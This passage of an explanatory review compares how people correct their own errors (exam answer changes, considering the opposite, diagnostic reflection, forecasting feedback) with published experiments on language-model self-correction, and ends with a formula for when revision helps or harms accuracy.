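Here δ is the average strength of the evidence, and the person responds when the total, x, reaches a threshold, +θ for one key or −θ for the other. People in a hurry use a low threshold, so a burst of noise can push x to the wrong one. Evidence keeps accumulating after the response, and if δ is large, x soon swings back and the person realises the mistake. Rabbitt likened this to a committee that acts before all the votes are in. If this explanation is right, people should correct themselves less well when the signal disappears quickly, and Rabbitt found that they do.

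Arbora Resulaj and colleagues found something similar with a slower movement. People watched a cloud of moving dots and pushed a handle towards one of two targets, about 20 centimetres away, to show which way the dots were drifting. They sometimes switched targets partway through the movement, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so people must have switched using evidence they had seen but not finished processing.

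These corrections therefore depend on evidence that arrives late, and people can make them without examining a belief. In about 15% of correct trials, the muscles of the wrong hand twitch before the correct hand responds. In *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, participants noticed fewer than a third of these near-misses, though they had stopped all of them. When a judgement stays hard no matter how long someone looks, δ is small and the later evidence adds little. Yeung and Summerfield report that people doing such tasks are often unsure whether they were right but seldom certain that they were wrong. Schwartz's belief in *Varghese* was even less like a slip, because no evidence about the case was still arriving.

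Catching an error is also not enough if it is too late to act. Vidal and colleagues describe the collision near Flaujac in France on August 3, 1985. A traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line while a delayed train was coming the other way. He realised his mistake almost immediately, but he had no radio link to the driver, and 35 people died.

### Changing an exam answer

Exams give people more time to reconsider their answers. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller studied what students do with that time. According to a later article by Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, the three researchers checked the multiple-choice psychology midterms of 1,561 students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changed answers, about half from wrong to right and a quarter from right to wrong. *Answer changing in multiple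 choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* cites an earlier study of a medical exam that produced similar figures. In *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (2019), Ouyang, Harik and colleagues analysed a much larger group of 27,830 people taking an exam for a US medical licence.

| Exam | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
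| Psychology midterm, Illinois | 51% | 25% | 23% |
| Medical exam, 2005 study | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| US medical licence | 42% | 29% | 27% |

About three in four students believe the opposite and expect to lose marks by changing answers. Of the pathology training directors surveyed in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, 83% had heard advice against changing answers. Kruger and colleagues attribute the belief to regret. In one of their experiments, people watched a contestant in a mock quiz show who either always stuck with a first answer or always switched. The number of right and wrong answers was the same in both versions, but viewers found switching away from a right answer more frustrating than sticking with a wrong one, and they remembered sticking as the better strategy. So people keep this mistaken belief despite plenty of experience of changing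 answers.

The improvement is real but small. Students in Illinois gained roughly half a question each. In one block of 40 to 45 questions, the medical candidates reviewed an average of 16 and left 14.6 of those answers unchanged. They changed an average of 0.59 answers from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, for a net gain of about a fifth of a question.

Two rates would help compare people with language models: the error correction rate, which is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the error introduction rate, which is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 answers were right before revision. If ten were right and six were wrong, the correction rate would be about 10% and the introduction rate 4%.

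Ouyang and colleagues suggest that candidates who are too cautious about changing answers put themselves at a disadvantage. This doesn't quite follow, because people change the answers they most doubt, and the next few changes they might have made could be worse than the ones they did make. An experiment described in The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* is more relevant. Students marked each answer as a guess or as known during a real exam. On the questions they were least sure about, those who stuck with their first answer were wrong more than half the time. But even an answer with a 45% chance of being right may be the best of four options. The decision should depend on whether another option now looks better, and Wirtz and colleagues themselves advise switching in that case, not whenever one feels doubt.

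Knowledge also helps people correct themselves. The strongest medical candidates changed 1.58 answers from wrong to right for every one they changed from right to wrong, while the ratio for those who failed the exam was 1.28. Not every change comes from thinking alone, since a later question can contain a clue to an earlier one.

### Arguing against oneself

Left to themselves, people tend to look for reasons why they are right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that this was why people are so often overconfident. In one experiment described in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people got 53% of two-way judgements right but were 68% confident on average. Koriat and colleagues used general-knowledge questions with two options. Arkes (1988) gives the example of asking whether the Sabines were part of ancient India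 or ancient Rome.

In the first experiment, participants listed reasons for and against both options before choosing one and stating how sure they were. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better than usual. In the second, participants chose an answer and then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Calibration improved only when they wrote a reason against it. Writing a supporting reason made little difference, probably because people had already thought of some. This is good evidence for Kornblith's description of ordinary reflection, but it also shows that people can do better when asked why they might be wrong.

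However, the benefit is in how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. In the second experiment, people had already picked their answers, so the exercise could not make those answers more accurate. When people start out overconfident, anything that makes them less sure will tend to improve calibration, even if they don't doubt their wrong answers more than their correct ones.

Thinking of reasons you might be wrong doesn't always improve calibration. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) tested 481 American lawyers who had cases heading for trial. The lawyers set a minimum goal for each case and estimated their chance of achieving it, and 44% fell short. Some of them also had to give reasons why they might fail, but they were no better calibrated than the rest. This may be because lawyers think about the other side's case anyway, or because the outcome depended on judges, juries and opponents,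 about whom they had no new information.

In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder, and typically rated the studies that agreed with them more highly. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which had little effect. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had found the opposite, and this largely removed the bias. A parallel experiment on judging other people's personalities gave similar results. General warnings have a poor record elsewhere too. Arkes notes, for example, that explaining hindsight bias to people and urging them to resist it did not work. An instruction to be fair doesn't tell people what to do differently, and most of them think they are already being fair.

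For numerical estimates there is a simpler method, which is to guess twice and take the average. Suppose two guesses have the same average squared error M, and r is the correlation between their errors, with any shared bias counted in. Then

average squared error of the mean = M × (1 + r)/2

If someone makes exactly the same mistake both times, the correlation between the errors (r) is 1 and averaging the two guesses doesn't help. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and averaging halves the squared error. Averaging can help even when the second guess is no better than the first, as long as it is wrong in a different way.

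Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again. The second guesses were less accurate on the whole, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. Averaging reduced the error by about 6% when people guessed again straight away, and by about 16% when they did so three weeks later, presumably because they had forgotten their first guess and it no longer influenced the second. The three-week reduction was roughly a third of the benefit of averaging with another person's guess.

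Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to get the same benefit without the wait. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), they asked people to estimate the dates of historical events. People then assumed their estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, and made a new one. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by about 4%, while people who simply guessed again gained almost nothing. Unlike Koriat's exercise, this method improves the answer itself, but it can't be used for questions such as whether a court case exists, which have no numerical estimates to average.

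Sylvain Moutier and Olivier Houdé (2003) tested whether training could reduce a well-known reasoning error. People who read a description of Linda, who sounds like a typical feminist, tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A 20-minute lesson on the relevant rule of probability did not help participants, but a lesson on resisting the first answer that came to mind, with warnings about the error, helped a great deal. Moutier and Houdé concluded that people already knew the rule and only had to stop themselves from answering too soon.

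That is probably right, but someone who is warned that a problem is a trap also learns that the obvious answer is probably wrong. People rarely get such a hint outside a laboratory. Nagel mentions an online study in which a weaker prompt, "let's think step by step", did not significantly improve people's answers to a set of trick questions.

### Second thoughts about a diagnosis

Kornblith's deliberating doctor has real counterparts. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses*, asked 42 residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 16 written cases. For some cases, the residents gave their first impression. For others, they listed the findings that fit their initial diagnosis, the findings that didn't and the expected findings that were missing, then did the same for alternative diagnoses. This procedure improved accuracy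 on the complex cases but made no difference on the routine ones.

In 2010 Mamede and colleagues induced diagnostic errors to test whether reflection could undo them. They showed 36 residents cases of certain diseases, followed by new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Second-year residents often gave the familiar diagnosis and did worse on these cases than on others. When they reviewed the cases using the reflection procedure, they recovered much of the lost accuracy.

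Other trials found no benefit. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told one group of residents to work quickly and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent about 20 seconds longer on each case, but both groups got around 45% right. That result is perhaps unsurprising, since the instruction resembles Lord's request to be fair. But Kathryn Lambe and colleagues (2018) gave medical students structured questions to guide their reflection, and that didn't improve accuracy either.

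Reflection probably helps doctors who know enough to make the right diagnosis but have gone wrong for another reason, such as a misleading resemblance. Mamede's 2010 cases were of this kind. The students may have lacked the knowledge to correct their mistakes. We can't estimate from these trials how many diagnostic errors in hospitals reflection could correct, because researchers chose the cases.

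### Learning from outcomes

Experts usually acquire the knowledge they lack from the outcomes of their earlier judgements. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein its successes among firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political predictions generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions are met, since people can feel equally sure either way.

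Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

Even accurate feedback may contain too little information. Marsh, Lozito and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using verification feedback to correct errors made on a multiple-choice test* that students who learn only that their answer to a short-answer question was wrong do no better on later tests. They need to see the right answer. The format of the question matters because learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are only two options, but reveals almost nothing when there are a thousand possible names.

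Weather forecasters get close to ideal feedback, since they state a probability of rain and find out within a day or so whether it rained. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) found American forecasters very well calibrated. Physicians in a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) did far worse. Only about one in five of the patients they considered very likely to have pneumonia had it. The physicians may have had good reason to treat a missed case as worse than a false alarm, but they could have acted on that by ordering X-rays even at low probabilities, without overstating the probability of pneumonia.

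This comparison doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, because weather forecasters also have excellent data and models. A Dutch experiment by Murphy and Harald Daan (1984) tested feedback more directly. Forecasters at Zierikzee made probability forecasts for a year, received an analysis of their errors, and then forecast for another year. Their probabilities tended to be too high in the first year, and this tendency shrank in the second. By then they also had another year of practice, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

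Forecasting tournaments extend the method to politics. In the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The organisers used a version of the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the forecaster's real belief is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

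q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Ordinary exam marking has no such property.

*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasters who had taken a course in probabilistic reasoning with others who hadn't. The course lasted less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. In each of the study's four years, the trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better. Both groups could see how their forecasts turned out, so the course must have added something beyond feedback. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) later found that the most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and in small steps, though they had new information to consider each time they thought again.

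## Can a language model correct itself with no outside input?

The Illinois students who changed their exam answers gained about half a question each without being told which answers were wrong. In 2023 researchers reported much larger gains for language models that reviewed their own work. Others soon found that some of the improvement came from outside help or from poor first attempts. Later experiments suggest that models can correct some mistakes unaided, mainly when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

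### The first reports

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. The method needs no training, only three prompts with a few worked examples in each. In one case the model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then commented that the loop was slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and rewrote the program to use the formula.

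Madaan and colleagues report that scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks when models revised their own answers, but that average mixes different kinds of score. For dialogue, judges compared the first reply with the revised one, and GPT-4's revised reply won 74.6% of the time. The paper counts this as a rise of 49.2 points from the 25.4% that the first reply won. If the two replies were equally good, each would win half the time, so the revised reply's lead over an even split is 24.6 points, half the reported rise.

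On school maths problems, self-correction raised the score by between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of all its solutions were wrong. Even if every solution it criticised was wrong, it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. In the odds formula, its approval therefore multiplied the odds that a solution was right by at most 1.3. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

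In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model try a task several times. After each failure, the model wrote a note about what went wrong and kept the last few notes for its next attempt. In a text-based game, it completed 130 of 134 household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. It solved 91% of the programming exercises in the HumanEval test, where GPT-4 had scored 80%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose by 20 points.

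The notes themselves seem to have helped. In one comparison on HotpotQA, models that wrote them scored 8 points higher than models that only saw their previous attempt. But the model also needed to know when it had failed, so Shinn and colleagues compared each HotpotQA answer with the correct one and told the model whether it matched. They write that the model corrected its mistakes without access to the true answer. It never saw that answer, but being told that its own was wrong is external feedback.

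### Stopping at the right answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much this kind of help mattered. They asked a model for an answer, told it to review the answer, and asked again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they consulted the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage correct on HotpotQA, GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge).

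| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopping when right | After two reviews, no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

If the process stops as soon as the answer is right, accuracy can't fall, because the model never gets to change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, guessing alone will raise it. CommonsenseQA has five options, so someone who knows that an answer is wrong and guesses twice among the other four, without repeating a guess, will be right half the time. Guessing this way would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. It would take GPT-4 to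 91%, more than the 85.5% it reached by reviewing.

Without the answer key, the models corrected some wrong answers but also changed some correct ones to wrong ones. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, then reported a mistake it had not made and changed its answer to a wrong one. On GSM8K, it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

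The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its maths score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. They tried three such prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. Accuracy fell every time, but this was GPT-4-Turbo's smallest drop. So the experiments show more clearly that review didn't help than that it does harm.

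Huang and colleagues also point out that reviewing an answer takes extra computation, which a model could use in other ways. One round of review takes three calls to the model. They instead asked a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 each maths question three times and took the most common answer, which doesn't require judging any answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Finally, Huang and colleagues re-examined a task from *Self-Refine* in which the model writes a text containing 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt hadn't clearly said to use all the words, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft included 81.8% of the words, more than the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising this better draft lowered the figure to 75.1%.

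### Finding the mistake

Many researchers had expected self-correction to work because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that this applies to language models. They argue that if a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, the difficulty of the underlying problem should have little effect on how well it performs.

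Researchers tested GPT-4 on tasks where an ordinary program can check any answer. The tasks were combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it and tried again if it found an error, for up to 15 rounds. This made the results worse in almost every task, largely because GPT-4 often rejected valid solutions.

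When a reliable program did the checking, results improved a great deal. It hardly mattered whether the program explained the mistake or only reported that there was one. Most of the gain remained even when Stechly and colleagues dropped the feedback altogether and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. A simple calculation shows why this can work. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

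chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 is correct is about 96%. A reliable checker can pick out the correct solution, so the model doesn't need to learn anything from its failures. Real attempts are less independent, since a model tends to fail on the same hard problems.

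In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Models generally struggled to find the mistake in a line of reasoning, even when it was unambiguous. But when the researchers gave them its location, the models did better on all five reasoning tasks. This is a generous hint, because it also reveals that there is a mistake. Still, the result suggests that models can often correct an answer that they would otherwise leave unchanged.

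*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) showed six models a student's faulty solution alongside the correct one, and the models still had trouble locating the error. A model may miss errors partly because it can't solve the problem itself, but this result suggests that better problem-solving alone would not remove the difficulty. The paper did not test self-correction, because the mistakes were other people's.

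In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the conflicting studies and attributed most of the conflict to how researchers had set up their experiments. Some experiments, like the HotpotQA part of *Reflexion*, used the answer key. Others started with a weak prompt. Madaan and colleagues used some worked examples for first answers that were wrong, while their examples for revision were right. Few studies compared self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as taking a majority vote.

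Kamoi and colleagues propose that tests of self-correction should start from the best answer the model can give with everything available to it during revision. By that standard, they found no major study in which a model had corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They found exceptions on tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born, which is easier than producing a complete and correct list.

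### Later comparisons

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares eleven correction methods, four of which use no outside information. In one method, CoVe, the model writes questions to test its draft and then answers them. Another, RCI, is the review procedure that Huang and colleagues had used on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The table shows the average change in percentage points from a plain first answer, and includes single-pass step-by-step reasoning for comparison. AQUA and MATH are also mathematics tests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

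| Method | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 |
| CoVe | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +5.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

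The largest gains are the least convincing. The average first score on GPQA was 18.6%, and one model scored 7.5%. Random guessing would score 25% if the questions kept their usual four options. Many first answers may therefore have failed for a trivial reason, such as a missing or unreadable choice, which any second attempt could fix. On GSM8K, a model that wrote out its steps the first time gained as much as one that revised its answer. Each test also used only about 100 questions, and the main results have no error bars.

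The gains on AQUA and MATH are harder to dismiss. Tie and colleagues also tracked right and wrong answers separately for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across three tests, CoVe corrected 41% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. That is a much better ratio than GPT-3.5 had achieved on GSM8K, though the net effect also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

DeepSeek-V3 gained little from any method. Tie and colleagues class it as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on the output of one. They suggest that such models already do much of their checking before they answer. If training can teach a model to do this, that would explain why an extra review adds less.

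*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found something similar with a different method. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 made 168 errors and corrected 26.8% of them when asked to check its work. DeepSeek-Chat, a much stronger model, made only 30 errors and corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly.

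The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 errors, and three more would have closed the gap with GPT-3.5. The two models also failed on different problems. DeepSeek's errors were on problems that a strong model couldn't solve, so they were probably harder to correct, whichever model made them. Any mistakes in the answer key would also matter more for DeepSeek because it made so few errors.

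Li also measured error detection and correction separately, with more surprising results. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10% of its own. Yet Claude corrected 29% of its errors, slightly more than GPT-3.5. It may have solved some problems afresh without detecting that its first attempt was wrong. But Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-3.5 was good at detecting errors or just tended to call solutions wrong, nor how many right answers either model would have changed to wrong ones.

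Li also asked the models to locate their errors, then gave them those locations as hints. The share of errors corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. Tyen and colleagues had found that correct locations help, so the most likely explanation for the declines is that GPT-3.5 and Claude often pointed to the wrong step. Over three rounds of checking, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68% and Claude's to 61%. However, Li counts the best result across the rounds, and a user without the answer key couldn't tell which round that was.

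### Logic puzzles, exams and word games

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) make the best case for self-correction without outside input in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They chose three types of task in which they thought a second look might help for different reasons. In the first, the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. In the second, it can reconsider a long line of reasoning. The third is word games, where several moves may be good and the review works more like a second opinion.

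Their clearest example of a checkable task is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver has to choose values that meet them all. One test problem had 19 variables and 40 conditions. There are 524,288 ways to assign the values, but checking one of them takes only 40 short steps.

For reasoning, they used BBEH, a collection of difficult puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions. The table shows scores before and after one revision, from 0 to 100 for every test except Codenames, which is scored from −3 to 3. "Gemini Pro" refers to two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.

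| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
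| Wordle | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5 | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5 | 42.3 → 43.7 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

On SAT, the models did distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large, the weakest on this task, corrected half of its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4 did the opposite on the checkable tasks used by Stechly and colleagues, where it kept rejecting valid solutions. The improvement could come from the newer models or from the different task.

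The results on HLE were quite different. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it lost 17 of those and gained 22 new ones, so its score rose to 27 even though most of its original right answers were gone. This is closer to answering the questions again than to correcting mistakes. At those rates, a model that started with many more right answers would have ended with a lower score.

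Stav and colleagues say they checked that the second prompt added no new information about the task. But on BBEH, the first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and asks for the exact string or number, or for one letter, while the last tells it that it may think step by step. Room to reason can matter a great deal, as it did in Nagel's pizza problem, so some of the gain on BBEH may come from reasoning that the model could have done the first time. This objection doesn't apply to HLE, where the first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning.

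The second SAT prompt also tells the model to check each condition in turn, while the first only asks for values that satisfy them all. Lord's request to be fair and his instruction to imagine the opposite result differ in the same way. Giving a model a procedure for checking is a legitimate way to help it. But the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done if the first prompt had told them to check their work before answering. It also doesn't compare the results with a majority vote.

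In Codenames, the model sees six words and gives a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to three of them and away from the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time and did worse after revision. Stav and colleagues conclude that it replaced clues by default instead of keeping the good ones. That may be right, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved, so a high rate of change is a warning sign but doesn't show that the new clues are worse. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence about revision. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 even though it never changed a guess, so revision can't have caused the drop.

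### Correcting biased or toxic answers

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that models with about 22 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could avoid harmful output, such as stereotypes and insults, when instructed to. They attribute this to the models' ability to follow instructions and to their having learned concepts such as discrimination, neither of which requires a model to find a fault in something it has already written.

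*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, recognise when self-correction has improved their answers. One test used questions that invite a stereotype but give too little information to answer, so the right answer is always that it's impossible to know. On questions about age, repeated instructions not to rely on stereotypes raised Mistral-7B's score from 59% to 87%, or to 99% if it also wrote out its reasoning. In a second test, the models had to continue a text without being toxic, and revision reduced toxicity slightly.

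The researchers then showed each model two of its own continuations and asked which was less toxic. Mistral-7B chose correctly less often than it had made its own text less toxic. Self-correction also made Mistral-7B worse at naming the stereotyped group in four of the six kinds of bias they examined. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can produce better answers without being sensitive to what makes those answers better.

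This is a useful warning against treating improvement as evidence of judgement, but the comparison is not quite fair. The two continuations came from random rounds of the same conversation, so some pairs may have been almost equally toxic and hard for anyone to tell apart. The gains on stereotypes also have a simpler explanation, because a model that always replied "unknown" would score 100% on these questions, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes makes that reply more likely. Kamoi and colleagues raise the related objection that researchers studying toxic text often don't ask for harmless text until the revision.

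A later paper with the same first author, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, is more favourable to self-correction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that performance settles over repeated rounds instead of swinging back and forth. They think the repeated instruction activates moral concepts inside the model and makes it less uncertain. This explains how an instruction can have a stable effect, but a stable answer can still be wrong, and the explanation doesn't require the model to compare its drafts.

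### Which tasks suit a second look?

Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each of the 23 kinds of puzzle in BBEH for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. Revision tended to help more on the kinds that scored higher on either measure. The correlation with gains from revision was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

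The biggest average gain was 16 points, on puzzles about working out facts from clues, such as who lives in which house. Working out who is lying from what people say about each other gained 13 points, and calculations with dates and times gained nearly as much. Recommending films lost 4 points, and recognising sarcasm and answering sports questions lost 2 to 3 points each. There were exceptions, such as questions about geometric shapes, which need a lot of reasoning but lost 2 points.

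The link with ease of checking fits the results on SAT and the exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues found. The link with reasoning is less certain, because a first prompt that asks for a short answer would do the most harm on puzzles that need the most reasoning. A second prompt that allows a longer answer would then help most on those same puzzles.

Self-correction therefore has the best chance when the question contains everything needed to check the answer and the check breaks down into steps the model can do reliably. The model also needs some skill at the task, or it will replace one bad answer with another. Multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options are a poor fit, because a model rechecking a right answer may switch to a plausible wrong one. Among factual questions, a model may be able to check one politician's birthplace from what it learned in training, but nothing in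 Schwartz's question to ChatGPT could have shown whether *Varghese* existed.

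## What decides whether a second pass helps or harms?

When a model revises its answers, some wrong ones become right and some right ones become wrong. The change in score shows only the net effect. Counting the two kinds of change separately can show when a second pass helps, and why the same model can improve a lot on logic puzzles but do slightly worse on a multiple-choice test.

### Two rates

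Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right. On revision it corrects a share c of the wrong answers (the error correction rate) and spoils a share e of the right ones (the error introduction rate). Its accuracy becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model corrects. Subtracting the original accuracy, p, leaves a change of (1 − p)c − pe. Revision therefore helps only if

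c/e > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 75% accuracy it is 3, so the correction rate has to be more than three times the introduction rate. At 95% it is 19, so a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will score lower even if it corrects every mistake. A highly accurate model therefore needs an error introduction rate near zero, because it has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct.

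Strong models would therefore gain less from revision than weak ones even without the deeper errors that Li attributes to them.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses this accounting to re-examine one of Huang and colleagues' results. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems at first and 183 after one unaided review. It had only nine wrong answers to correct, so it must have spoiled between 8 right answers, if it corrected none of its errors, and 17, if it corrected all nine. The published totals can't narrow this range. In the version with the answer key, the score rose to 195. GPT-4 never revised a right answer in that version, so it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones.

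### Mistral Large on two tasks

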